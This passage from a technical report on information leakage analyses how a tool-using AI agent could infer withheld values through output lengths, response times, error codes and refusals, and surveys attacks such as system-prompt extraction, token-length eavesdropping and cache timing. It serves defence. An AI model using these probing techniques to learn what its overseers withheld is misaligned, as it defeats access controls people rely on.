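| Program A | 8.17 bits | 55.83 bits | About 1 in 8 | About 61 bits |
| Program B | 9 bits | 55 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ | 9 bits |

Program A reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while an observer of program B has practically no chance of guessing it. Yet program B is slightly worse when judged by mutual information. Mutual information is an average, so revealing 64 bits in an eighth of cases counts about the same as revealing 8 bits every time. A payroll tool would behave like program A if its error message printed the full bank account number of one employee in eight and nothing useful about the others.

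Fano's inequality is a standard formula for converting remaining entropy into a minimum chance that the observer guesses wrong. Smith shows that this minimum can be very loose. For a random 32-bit number whose last 5 bits are visible, the inequality gives a minimum of 81%, but the true chance of a wrong guess is above 99.99999%. A defender who fears a single correct guess should calculate the chance of one directly.

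Min-entropy leakage can also miss differences in risk between programs. Smith describes another program that prints everything except the last three bits of the secret, so the observer always has eight possibilities left. Its leakage is almost the same as program A's, but it is more dangerous if the observer can try several guesses. If a wrong guess would set off an alarm, program A may be worse, because the observer knows when it has the answer and can avoid guessing the rest of the time.

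Measuring only the most revealing observation doesn't work either. Smith notes that under such a measure, an ordinary password checker scores as badly as a program that prints the password, because a lucky guess reveals the whole password.

### Partial and approximate guesses

Vulnerability gives credit only for an exact guess. An agent that places a colleague's salary within one band of the truth may already have learned most of what the personnel office wanted to hide. In *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012) introduced g-leakage to cover such cases. It uses a gain function, *g*(*w*, *s*), which states how much the observer benefits from guess *w* when the secret is *s*. The observer's best expected gain replaces the chance of being right:

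Vul*g*(*S*) = max*w* Σₛ *P*(*s*) *g*(*w*, *s*)

Vul*g*(*S*|*O*) = Σₒ max*w* Σₛ *P*(*s*) *P*(*o*|*s*) *g*(*w*, *s*)

The g-leakage is log₂ of the ratio of the agent's best expected gain after seeing the signal to its best expected gain before. If the gain is 1 for an exact guess and 0 otherwise, this equals min-entropy leakage. Other gain functions can reward a close guess, a correct guess about part of the secret or one of its properties, or success within a set number of tries.

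Like the status line, a signal that shows only whether the band is odd or even has two outcomes and leaks 1 bit about the exact band. The table shows the observer's chance of success at three goals.

| Goal | No signal | Status line | Odd or even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the exact band | 1/16 | 2/16 | 2/16 |
| Come within one band | 3/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 |
| Say whether the band is 13 or higher | 12/16 | 16/16 | 12/16 |

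An observer who wants a rough idea of the salary gains 1 bit from the status line and 0.42 bits from the odd-or-even signal. An observer who wants to know whether the employee is senior gains nothing from the odd-or-even signal. So the defender has to decide which disclosures would do harm before calculating anything. A company that doesn't want the agent to know who is senior should use the last row, where the status line fully reveals the answer.

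### Repeated and adaptive observation

An agent can call a tool repeatedly, often with different arguments. Köpf and Basin modelled this kind of repeated measurement in *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* (2007), which expresses an observer's remaining uncertainty as a function of the number of measurements. They applied the model to the timing and power use of cryptographic hardware, but it fits any tool whose input the observer can choose.

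*Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021), a set of lecture slides, explains the model for deterministic programs. Each input the observer can choose sorts the possible secrets into groups, and the output shows which group contains the actual secret. A strategy for the observer is a tree, with every secret possible at the root. The observer picks an input, the tree branches into the resulting groups, and on each branch the observer picks the next input. To measure what *n* queries can reveal, the analyst finds the tree of depth *n* that leaves the least uncertainty, using Shannon entropy, min-entropy or another measure.

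An adaptive observer chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, while a non-adaptive one chooses all its queries in advance. Agents are normally adaptive, because they see each tool result before making the next call.

The difference is large for a tool that reports whether the hidden band is above a threshold. This table gives the chance of a correct guess under the best strategy of each kind. The last column is for a tool that reports only whether the band equals a number the agent names.

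| Questions | Thresholds, adaptive | Thresholds, fixed in advance | "Is it exactly this band?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/16 | 2/16 | 2/16 |
| 2 | 4/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 8/16 | 4/16 | 4/16 |
| 4 | 16/16 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| 15 | 16/16 | 16/16 | 16/16 |

All three columns start at the same value, so the leakage of a single call does not predict what a series of calls will reveal. After three calls, the agent has a 25% chance of guessing the withheld value if it asks exact-match questions, and a 50% chance if it uses adaptive thresholds. Smith raised this concern about min-entropy leakage, contrasting a password check with a binary search. A designer who caps the number of calls therefore needs the whole column, not just the first entry.

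Finding the best tree takes a lot of computation. In the method that Bultan describes, the work grows with the number of possible inputs raised to the power *r*ⁿ, where *r* is the largest number of groups an input can produce and *n* is the number of questions. For 15 thresholds, two groups and four questions, that factor is 15¹⁶, or more than 10¹⁸. A greedy method, which just makes a good choice at each step, takes far less computation. But it can underestimate the leakage, because an observer using the best tree may learn more.

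An agent learns nothing new by repeating the same query to a deterministic tool, because the answer never changes, but repeating a query with a noisy signal averages out the noise. In the response-time example, one lookup gives the agent a 1.7/16 chance of guessing the band correctly. If the delays are independent, five lookups raise that chance to 1.93/16. More lookups bring it closer to 2/16 but never past it, because response times can only separate bands 1 to 12 from bands 13 to 16.

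### A minimum number of queries

Mutual information is a poor guide to a single guess, but it is convenient for long series of queries. If no query can leak more than *I* bits, then *n* queries leak at most *n* × *I* bits, even if the observer adapts. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use this to estimate how many queries an attacker needs to extract something from a language model. To keep the probability of failure down to ε, they calculate that the attacker needs at least

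*N* ≥ log₂(1/ε) / *I*

queries. For example, if each query leaks 0.1 bits and the attacker accepts a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives 67 queries. Doubling the leakage halves the number.

The formula does not hold for every secret. For *K* equally likely secrets, Kaneko and Baldwin first derive a longer version:

*N* ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*

The short version follows from the longer version only when *K* is large enough, which for a 1% failure rate means about 211 secrets or more. The paper states the short version as a general theorem, but the salary band is a counterexample. With 1 bit per answer and a 1% failure rate, the short version gives a minimum of seven questions, although four are always enough to identify the band. The longer version gives a correct minimum of three. A defender who used the short version to set a limit of six questions would not have protected the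 salary band.

One experiment tested attacks on system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. An attack succeeded if the text it recovered scored at least 0.80 on a standard measure of overlap with the hidden prompt. The attacker could send up to 2,000 queries. It saw the model's answer, either alone or with the probabilities of the answer's words, the model's written reasoning, or both.

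Kaneko and Baldwin tested two adaptive attacks, which revised their requests based on the model's replies, and one that only paraphrased a list of prepared requests. No adaptive attack needed fewer queries than the short formula predicts, and the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the leakage. The adaptive attacks were faster when the attacker could see the model's word probabilities or reasoning. The paraphrasing attack needed far more queries and did not follow the formula, because it did not use what earlier replies had revealed.

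These results support the general relationship for long hidden texts, but the measured bits describe how much a reply revealed about whether the attack had succeeded, not how much it revealed about the words of the prompt. The estimation methods also tend to underestimate leakage. Because the formula divides by leakage, an underestimate makes the required number of queries look too high, and a limit based on it would allow too many queries.

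### From available information to a successful inference

All these calculations assume an ideal observer that knows the probability table, has the right prior and can do any amount of computing. Smith calls this a worst-case viewpoint. A program that gives a different output for every secret counts as a total leak, even if working backwards from the output would take too long in practice. The assumption of unlimited computing matters when the secret is a long random key, but it makes little difference when the secret is one of 16 salary bands, because an observer can quickly check them all.

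Köpf and Basin list two conditions for a successful side-channel attack. The attacker must be able to extract information about the key from its measurements, and then recover the key from that information. Their model deals with the first condition. Standaert, Malkin and Yung's framework for evaluating cryptographic devices combines information-theoretic measures of what a device leaks with security measures of what an attacker achieves.

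An AI agent can fail at the second step because it doesn't notice that one lookup took longer than another, or doesn't know that senior staff trigger an extra check. It may also ask poor questions, as in the paraphrasing attack, or combine the answers incorrectly. A leakage of 4 bits means that the signal contains enough information to identify the band, but only a test of the agent can show whether the agent identifies it.

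A low figure is more useful to a defender because it is an upper limit on what any observer, including a future model, can infer. But like the test of a release policy, it covers only the signals the tester included.

Figures in bits can also measure influence on an output rather than knowledge of a secret. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, estimate how strongly each part of a prompt influences what a language model writes by calculating how the output would shift if that part changed slightly. In their example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the hiring agent obeys it. The instruction scores 82 bits of influence on the agent's recommendation, compared with 27 bits for the employer's criteria. A salary band with 16 values holds only 4 bits, so these scores are on a different scale from the leakage figures above. A high score for a file size would show that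 the size affected the agent's output, but the agent might only have repeated the size without inferring anything from it.

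## Checking lengths and response times

Researchers have measured leaks through lengths and response times since the 1990s. In most of these studies, the observer was someone reading a redacted document or eavesdropping on a network. An agent that calls tools is in a different position, so a defender needs to know which of these signals it could observe.

### The width of a blacked-out word

In 2004 the cryptographer David Naccache and the graduate student Claire Whelan worked out a word that the US government had blacked out of a declassified memo to President Bush. The word appeared in a sentence about what a member of Egyptian Islamic Jihad had told "an XXXXXXXX service". Anyone who could read the published memo could attempt the same inference.

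*Illuminating Blacked-Out Words* (Markoff, 2004) describes a method for narrowing down what a blacked-out word could be. One program straightened the page, which had been copied at a tilt of about half a degree, and another identified the font as Arial. Naccache and Whelan then measured the blacked-out area in pixels, calculated each dictionary word's width in Arial, and ruled out every word that differed from the measured width by more than three pixels.

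That left 1,530 candidates, according to *US intelligence exposed as student decodes Iraq memo* (Butler, 2004). A grammar program cut them to 346, and a person read through those and cut them to seven: Ugandan, Ukrainian, Egyptian, uninvited, incursive, indebted and unofficial. Naccache thought "Egyptian" was the most likely. Narrowing 1,530 words to seven provides 7.8 bits of information, all from knowledge of English and of the world. A language model has plenty of both, so it could infer more from the same width than a simple dictionary search can.

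Naccache accepted that the method would work poorly on more than two or three blacked-out words in a row, because the number of possible combinations grows too fast.

In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) studied redaction in PDF files. A PDF can store the position of each letter in units of 1/6,000 of an inch for a 12-point font, so a reader doesn't have to measure pixels. Most of the redaction tools they examined delete the word and leave a gap of exactly the same width. Words of equal width, such as "martian", "templar" and "mineral" in Times New Roman, remain impossible to tell apart.

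Microsoft Word's "Save as PDF" command adds a second leak. It corrects small letter-spacing errors that build up from left to right along a line. If somebody redacts a name after saving the file, the letters to the right of the gap stay where the name put them, so the visible text carries information about the hidden text.

Bland and colleagues simulated redactions in newspaper articles and calculated what a reader with the file could learn. The table gives their results for surnames in 10-point type. Some surnames are more common than others, and identifying one takes 13.1 bits of information on average.

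| Font and source of the PDF | Bits leaked | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, width only | 7.8 | 28% |
| Times New Roman, saved from Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59% |
| Calibri, saved from Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 81% |

In Courier, where every letter has the same width, the gap reveals only the number of letters, which provides 2.7 bits of information. The prior matters as much as the font. If all 151,671 surnames were equally likely, a guess based on the width in Times New Roman would be correct less than 1% of the time. With 566 equally likely country names, it would be correct 77% of the time.

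Numbers are much safer to black out than names, because fonts nearly always give all digits the same width. The width of a blacked-out salary band therefore reveals only whether the band has one digit or two, as the file size did in the staffing example.

The method worked less well on real documents than in simulations. In three collections of US government documents, Bland and colleagues found 778 vulnerable redactions, where the text had been removed but the spacing still leaked information about it. They checked 769 of these against a dictionary of about seven million names. Only three had a single match, and more than half had none, often because the name took a form that the dictionary lacked. Among redactions with matches, the median number of matches was 494 in one collection and 1,081 in another. They conclude that the method rules out candidates but does not by itself establish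 what the redacted text was.

Two court documents still contained the text under their redactions, so the true names were known. The spacing left 24 candidates for one name and 210 for the other. The true names were only the 14th and 127th most common on their lists, so guessing the most common name would have been wrong both times. With a short list of suspects, such as the staff of one department, the same spacing might well have been enough to identify the names.

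The safest remedy is to replace the name with a meaningless word in the original document before making the PDF, as the US National Security Agency advises. Converting the page to an image protects less and removes the searchable text. In a test with 12-point type at an ordinary scanning resolution, it cut the leak from about 11 bits to about 8. Widening the gap to a standard size works better, but it moves the surrounding words, and some legal rules forbid changing anything outside the redaction.

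### Token lengths in encrypted chats

Encryption hides what a message says but usually not how long it is. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, adds only a small constant to a message's length. This matters for chatbots because they send a reply one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time, as soon as the model produces each one.

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network eavesdropper could work out the length of each token from the sizes of the encrypted packets. The lengths alone leave many possibilities. For example, a sentence with gaps for a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun has almost 800,000 grammatical completions.

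Weiss and colleagues narrowed these down by training two language models to translate sequences of lengths into English. The first reconstructed the opening sentence of a reply, and the second reconstructed each later sentence, using the previous reconstruction as context. They trained both on public conversations with GPT-4, because chatbots reuse stock phrases, especially at the start of a reply.

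On 10,000 test replies, the attack recovered the topic of 53% of opening sentences and reconstructed 27% with high accuracy. The success rate was 38% for entire replies and 28% for opening sentences about topics outside the training data. On traffic captured from four OpenAI and Microsoft services, it ranged from 18% to 53%, depending on the service and how the service grouped its tokens.

These figures measure how well topics were recovered more than facts. Weiss and colleagues counted a reconstruction as a success if it scored above 0.5 on a measure of similarity in meaning, a threshold they took from a survey of 100 people. One reconstruction that passed turned a sentence about alcohol and liver function into one about alcohol and sleep. Revealing the topic is a serious loss of privacy for someone who wanted to hide the subject of a conversation, but an observer looking for a particular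 detail would often get it wrong.

Most of the affected companies fixed the problem within a month of hearing about it in February 2024. One common fix was to add random text of varying length to each message.

### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked whether an eavesdropper could identify a conversation's topic without reconstructing any text. Such an attack would also threaten services that send several tokens at once, because it needs only the general pattern of packet sizes and delays.

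The researchers chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and wrote 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers on a scale that combines the share of flagged conversations that were flagged correctly with the share of target conversations that the classifier found. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and they put random guessing at 50%. In their results, 17 of the 28 models scored above 97%. Classifiers usually did better with sizes than with times. For Mistral Large, the best classifier scored 100% with sizes alone and 64% with times alone. Scores were lower for Amazon's and Google's models, at 71% to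 84%.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic, an eavesdropper could find at least 20% of the target conversations for 17 models without any false alarms. This projection goes well beyond the data. For two other models, the share of correct flags drops from 100% to 2.3% when the eavesdropper tries to find 10% of the targets instead of 5%. One false alarm among roughly 2,300 unrelated test conversations would produce that drop. A result of 100% therefore means that there were no false alarms among about that many conversations, too few to establish a false-alarm rate below one in 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading.

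The researchers reported the problem to the providers in June 2025 and published their findings in November. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. According to Microsoft, OpenAI added a field named "obfuscation" that holds random text of varying length, Azure copied it, and Mistral added a similar field.

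McDonald and Bar Or tested three remedies on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was vulnerable and resisted all of them.

| Remedy | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in bursts |
| Adding dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

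Microsoft considers its padding good enough to remove the practical risk. The padding hides the length of each token but not the delays or the overall size of the reply. A score of 92.9% is compatible with Microsoft's view because target conversations were common in the test but would be rare in real traffic, where even a few false flags would outnumber the correct ones.

Grouping tokens worked better for most other models, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Gemini 1.5 Flash already sent about 55 tokens at a time and still scored 83.5%.

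Eavesdroppers can also watch agents. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied agents that run on a user's own computer and visit 70 to 140 websites per question. An observer such as an internet provider could recover over 73% of the content of the user's question, by their measure, from the sites visited and the timing of the visits. The agent was the source of the leak, so the study gives no evidence about what an agent can infer.

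### When length depends on a match

Compression creates a different kind of length leak. Compression programs save space by replacing a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier appearance. An observer that can add text to a message containing a secret can therefore test guesses about the secret, because a correct guess repeats part of it and makes the compressed message slightly shorter.

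The CRIME attack of 2012 used this to recover secrets from encrypted web traffic. The attacker could influence what the victim's browser sent and see the size of the result. BREACH, published the following year, applied the idea to the compressed web pages a server sends back.

Compressed length is dangerous because it can let an observer confirm a secret one piece at a time. A six-digit code has a million possible values, but an observer who learns whether each added digit is right needs at most 60 guesses. In practice the signal is noisier, because other repetitions in the message also change its compressed length.

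An agent could be in this position without network access. Suppose a tool appends the agent's notes to a file that also holds a hidden record, compresses the file, and returns the compressed size. The agent then controls part of the input and sees the length. Compressing the hidden record separately removes the leak and uses a little more storage. Padding is a weaker remedy because the agent can submit many guesses.

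### Why secret work takes a variable time

Programs often skip work they don't need, and whether they need it can depend on a secret. *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (2009) explains this with a calculation that many encryption systems perform, raising a number to a secret power. In the simplest version, the program goes through the secret key one bit at a time. It squares a running total for every bit, and it does an extra multiplication only if the bit is 1. For a key with *n* bits, of which *w* are ones, the time is roughly

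*T* = *n* × (time to square) + *w* × (time to multiply).

Since *n* is public, the total time reveals *w*, which gives only about 6 bits of information about a random 1,024-bit key. But the duration of each multiplication also depends on its input, so an observer who times many runs with different known inputs can work out the key itself.

In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), Kocher showed that an observer who could accurately time a device's private-key operations could break widely used encryption. The attack needed little computing power, and the observer often had to know only the encrypted messages that the device was processing.

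Ordinary software may, for example, stop a search at the first match, just as the payroll tool may run its extra check only for senior staff. *Queuing for Secrets* (2026) describes timing attacks by a client that sends web requests to a server. An agent that can run code is in a similar position. The client first sends requests of known types and builds a model of how long each type takes. It then times requests of an unknown type and uses the model to identify them.

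Network delay makes response times noisy. To correct for this, the client in *Queuing for Secrets* pairs each request with a second one that takes the server almost no computation, such as a redirect. The second request's time approximates the network delay, so the client subtracts it from the first request's time.

Language models also leak information through timing, because they produce replies token by token and the total time roughly shows how many tokens they wrote. McDonald and Bar Or summarise work by Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, who used this to infer the target language of a translation or the category a model had chosen. An agent that sends hidden data to a second model and waits for the answer could learn something in the same way, even if the harness keeps the answer in a variable.

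Some services also speed up their models by guessing several easy tokens ahead and checking them together, which makes predictable text arrive faster. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, posted in February 2026, reproduces the abstracts of two studies of this technique. In one, Carlini and Nasr, acting as eavesdroppers, identified the topic of conversations with open-source systems with over 90% precision. With ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between particular messages or infer the user's language. The other study identified which of 50 prompts a user had sent with over 75% accuracy at a low level of randomness, compared with 2% by chance.

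### Shared prompt caches

Many language-model services save their work on a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins with the same text. This prompt caching makes the first token of the reply arrive sooner. If customers share a cache, a fast reply shows that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. In each test, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account, acting as an observer who was another customer of the same service, sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared 250 response times for the second account's prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts, and reported caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

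Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, including OpenAI's service for converting text into numerical vectors, customers in different organisations shared a cache. After the researchers told the providers, at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations.

A single response time was informative but unreliable. Gu and colleagues measured how well a single response time distinguishes cached prompts from new ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the client measured the time, the services with globally shared caches scored between 0.71 and 0.90. On one service, Replicate, a time reported by the server separated cached from new prompts perfectly.

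An observer can't average out the noise by repeating the test, because its own request caches the prompt and makes the next attempt fast too. It also has to know or guess how the other prompt begins. These limits make it hard to discover an unknown document, but easier to test a few candidates for a blank in a familiar template.

Cache sharing within an organisation can still be a risk. Gu and colleagues mention that one employee could learn about a chief executive's prompts. An agent using the same company account could do the same if it were able to send its own requests to the service and time them. Giving the agent a separate cache removes this leak, but it means repeating work that the company has already paid for.

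*Mirage* (2026) keeps the shared cache and monitors for many different requests that probe the same opening text. After enough of them, it draws the response time from the same distribution whether or not the prompt was in the cache, except with a small probability δ. If δ were 2%, for example, an observer who started with even odds could be right at most 51% of the time after one such probe. The guarantee applies only after the system detects the probing, and it assumes that the delays between later tokens reveal nothing more than the first delay does.

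### Choosing a remedy

Padding every reply to the same length, at least that of the longest reply, removes the length signal but makes every short reply as large as the longest one. Rounding lengths up to a few standard sizes adds less padding. With four standard sizes, a reply's length leaks at most 2 bits.

Random padding offers less protection if the agent can repeat a request. Suppose a tool adds between 0 and 15 bytes at random to a payroll record, and the agent wants to know whether the pay band has one digit or two. Most of the possible sizes fit both answers, but the smallest is possible only with one digit and the largest only with two. Each request has a 1 in 16 chance of producing the size that settles the question, so the agent has a better than even chance of seeing it within 11 requests and a 96% chance within 50. If the tool chooses the padding once and reuses it for the same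 record, repeating the request gives the agent no new information.

Sending data in batches hides the sizes and times of the individual pieces. The observer still sees the number of batches, and the user waits longer for each batch. Most tools already return complete results to an agent, so batching would change little inside an agent system unless the harness passes on partial results.

To keep response times from revealing withheld information, a programmer can make both branches of a program take equally long or remove the branching. This works well for small pieces of encryption code but is harder for a tool that queries several databases, because caches and network delays also affect the tool's speed.

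A fixed response schedule can hide timing differences without changes to the tool. If the harness returns every payroll lookup after exactly two seconds, the agent can't tell a fast lookup from a slow one. But this makes every lookup as slow as the slowest one the harness allows for, and any lookup that overruns still stands out. The harness could instead hold each result until the next whole second. Most results would then arrive sooner, but if a lookup takes 0.9 seconds for junior staff and 1.1 for senior staff, the agent would receive the results after one and two seconds, which makes the difference much easier to notice.

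A coarser clock is the least disruptive defense. The harness can leave out elapsed times or round them to the nearest minute, which affects only tasks that depend on precise timing. But an agent that can start many lookups in one step can accumulate small differences until they are measurable. A clock that counts seconds doesn't show a single 20-millisecond delay, but 500 of them add up to ten seconds. A coarse clock therefore works best with a limit on the number of calls.

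### What a tool-using agent would see

The studies above had observers in quite different positions, and only some of those positions resemble an agent's.

| Signal | Observer in the studies | Would an agent see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Width of a redaction | A reader of the document | Yes, if it receives the page image or can inspect the PDF; plain extracted text may leave the width out |
| Packet sizes and gaps | A network eavesdropper | Not normally, unless it has a tool that records network traffic |
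| Compressed length | Someone who adds text and sees the size | Only if a tool compresses its text together with the secret and reports a size |
| Response time of a server | A client sending requests | Yes, if it can run code with a clock or the harness reports times |
| Prompt-cache timing | Another customer | Only if it can send and time its own requests to a shared cache |

The success rates of Weiss and colleagues' attack and of Whisper Leak are therefore weak evidence about what a normal agent can infer, because it reads tool results after the harness has decrypted them. The agent sees other lengths, including file sizes, the number of records in a reply, and the number of asterisks that a redaction tool puts in place of a name. The asterisks can reveal how many characters the name has, as the width of a redaction does in Courier, where every character is equally wide.

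An agent without a clock may still get timing information. Gu and colleagues found that more than half of the services they tested included the server's processing time in their replies, often in undocumented parts. A harness that passes on the complete reply would give the agent this figure as text.

No published study appears to have tested whether an AI agent can recover a withheld value from the output lengths or response times of its tools. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) uses agents assisted by language models to discover and analyse side-channel leaks, but researchers assign them that task. Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Unredact Text* (2024) discusses using language models to guess redacted words, and one commenter there warned that a redaction program still left character counts in its files.

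In the closest experiment, Weiss and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo an explanation of the token-length puzzle, a solved example and a list of lengths, and asked for the sentence. It could not do the task effectively. They reported a success rate of 0.07% for their baseline and 53% for the models they had trained. This shows that a model from early 2024 could not decode long sequences of lengths from a single prompt. It is weak evidence about a current agent with a short list of candidates, because that agent could write a program to compare each candidate with the length it sees, as Whelan did in less than a week.

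## Checking error codes and refusals

Even if a harness pads every reply and hides the clock, the agent still learns whether its request worked. If success depends on a withheld value, a failure message gives the agent information about that value. Security researchers call such a system an oracle because anyone who can send it requests can use the replies to test guesses about a secret.

### "Forbidden" or "not found"

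Suppose the personnel office keeps disciplinary files on a few employees and doesn't let the staffing agent read them. The agent requests the file on employee 217. If the server returns "forbidden" when a file exists and "not found" when there is none, the agent learns whether the employee has a disciplinary record without reading the file.

If 5% of employees have a file, an agent that always guesses "no file" is right 95% of the time. The error code raises that to 100%, a min-entropy leakage of only 0.07 bits. That figure understates the harm, because for the one employee in 20 who has a file, the agent's estimate that the file exists rises from 5% to 100%. The agent learns nothing from a "forbidden" response to a request for the hidden salary band, because it already knows that every employee has one.

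The RFC Editor's *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110) defines the numbered status codes that web services use to report failures. Code 403 means the server understood the request but refuses to fulfil it. Code 404 means the server found no resource at that address or "is not willing to disclose that one exists". A server can therefore hide a forbidden resource by answering 404 instead of 403.

The standard permits this but doesn't require it. It also recommends that servers explain client errors and state whether the problem is temporary or permanent. A developer who follows that advice for every error will write messages that distinguish a forbidden record from a missing one.

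Other codes can reveal more. Code 410 means a record is no longer available, probably for good, which implies that it once existed. If a client requests part of a file beyond its end, the server may return 416 and should then give the file's current length. Code 409 reports a conflict with existing data, and the server should include enough detail for the user to find the cause. An agent that always gets 404 when it tries to read a hidden file might therefore discover the file by trying to create one with the same number.

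### Testing for existence leaks

Two testing tools from 2026 check for this leak automatically. *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2026) adds a check to EvoMaster, a program that sends many generated requests to a web service. EvoMaster looks for a type of record where one read request got 403 and another got 404, then combines the two requests into a single test and runs them again to confirm the codes.

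A 404 can be harmless if the user owns the folder that would hold the missing record, since owners may know what their folders contain. EvoMaster therefore requests that folder as the same user. If this request also fails, EvoMaster reports a leak; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

Sahin and colleagues ran EvoMaster on each service ten times, for an hour each. It found existence leaks in two of eight deliberately vulnerable services, though for one of them only in some runs. In a separate collection of 36 services, it found leaks in one. Only 15 of those 36 require users to log in, and a service without logins has little reason to forbid anything, so one in 15 is the more useful figure. That figure is probably too low, because EvoMaster can find a leak only if its requests happen to trigger both codes.

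Overly detailed errors were more common. Six of the 36 services returned stack traces, which list the functions a program was running when it failed. A stack trace can show which branch the program took, and the choice of branch may depend on a secret.

The check also assumes that services use status codes correctly. A Norwegian child-benefit system answered one failed request with code 200, which means success, and reported the failure only in the response text. An agent reads the text as well as the code, so a service could pass the check and still leak information through its wording.

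*AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) describes a scanner that logs in as two or more users and lists the records each may see. It then requests another user's record and a record that doesn't exist, and reports a leak if the status codes differ. AuthProbe rates this leak as low severity. By default it blocks a software release only for high-severity problems, so a team that wants to keep the existence of records secret has to change the setting.

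Barach's tests don't show whether this probe works. One of the two test services gave every record to any logged-in user, so it never returned "forbidden". The other always returned "not found". Both tools also check for existence only through read requests, so they would miss a leak that appears only when the agent tries to create a record.

### How single bits add up

An existence leak reveals the answer to one yes/no question. An observer that can ask many such questions can recover much more, as in the padding oracle attack on encrypted messages.

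In *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002), Vaudenay studied systems that encrypt messages in fixed-size blocks, typically of 8 bytes. The sender pads the last block in a set format, and the receiver checks the padding after decrypting. If the format is wrong, the receiver usually returns an error.

An attacker who intercepts an encrypted message can send altered versions to the receiver and see which ones produce an error. This lets the attacker recover the original message without learning the key, by testing guesses about one byte at a time. A byte has 256 possible values, so finding the right one takes about 128 attempts on average, and an 8-byte block takes about 1,024. Without the error, the attacker would have to consider 2⁶⁴ possible blocks, or about 18 billion billion.

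A byte holds 8 bits of information, so recovering one in 128 attempts reveals an average of only one sixteenth of a bit per attempt. A defender who looked at just one error message could easily dismiss it.

Vaudenay compared how protocols handled padding errors. TLS 1.0, which protected web traffic, ended the session after an error, so an attacker could make only one wrong guess per session. A version of TLS for mobile phones sent a warning and usually carried on, which made the full attack possible. IPSEC logged the error and discarded the message without replying, but Vaudenay thought even the lack of a response could reveal whether the padding was valid.

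Agent systems resemble the mobile-phone protocol because the harness passes errors back to the model so that it can try again. Suppose a bonus tool rejects any amount above a limit that depends on the employee's band. An agent that adjusts the amount after each error is searching for the limit, even if it is only trying to get the request accepted. If each band has its own limit, four well-chosen amounts could identify the band, as four threshold questions did earlier.

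Vaudenay's remedy is to check that a message is authentic before checking its padding. Altered messages then fail the authenticity check, whatever their padding looks like. If a system checks the padding first, returning the same error message for both failures may not be enough, because one failure can take longer than the other. In February 2003 the encryption library OpenSSL began to run the authenticity calculation even after the padding check failed, so both failures took nearly the same time.

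### When a refusal depends on the answer

Some database tools answer questions about groups but refuse any question whose answer would expose one person. The refusal itself can expose that person. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim analysed this problem in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005), where the auditor is the program that decides whether to answer each question.

Suppose a tool reports the highest salary band in any group, but refuses if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal somebody's band. The agent asks about Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, and the tool answers 14. The agent then asks about Ana, Ben and Carla.

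- If at least one of the three is in band 14, the answer is 14 again. This doesn't determine anybody's band, so the tool gives the answer.
- If none of them is in band 14, the true answer is lower, perhaps 11. That answer would show that Dev is in band 14, so the tool refuses.

An agent that knows the rule can work out from the refusal that Dev is in band 14, which the refusal was meant to hide.

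The same approach works on a large scale. Suppose the values are exact salaries, all different, and the agent doesn't know who earns the most. If the agent divides the people into groups of four, leaving out one person produces a refusal for a quarter of the groups. When the tool answers instead, the agent leaves out a second person, which produces a refusal for another quarter of the groups. On average, the agent learns one exact salary from every two groups, or an eighth of all the salaries.

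Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed that an auditor should decide whether to refuse a new question using only the questions so far and the answers it has already given, without looking at the data or the new question's true answer. The observer also has those questions and answers and could simulate the decision, so a refusal can't add to what the observer knows.

In the example, a simulatable auditor checks every answer to the second question that is consistent with its first answer. Some of those answers would expose Dev, so it refuses the second question whoever is in band 14, even when the true answer would be harmless. If exactly one of the four people is in band 14, and each is equally likely to be that person, the original tool answers the second question 75% of the time and the simulatable auditor never does.

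The same test applies to simple access rules. A rule that blocks every request for a salary band is simulatable, but a rule that blocks the request only when the band is 13 or above is not, because a refusal reveals that the employee is senior.

### Denials in tool-calling agents

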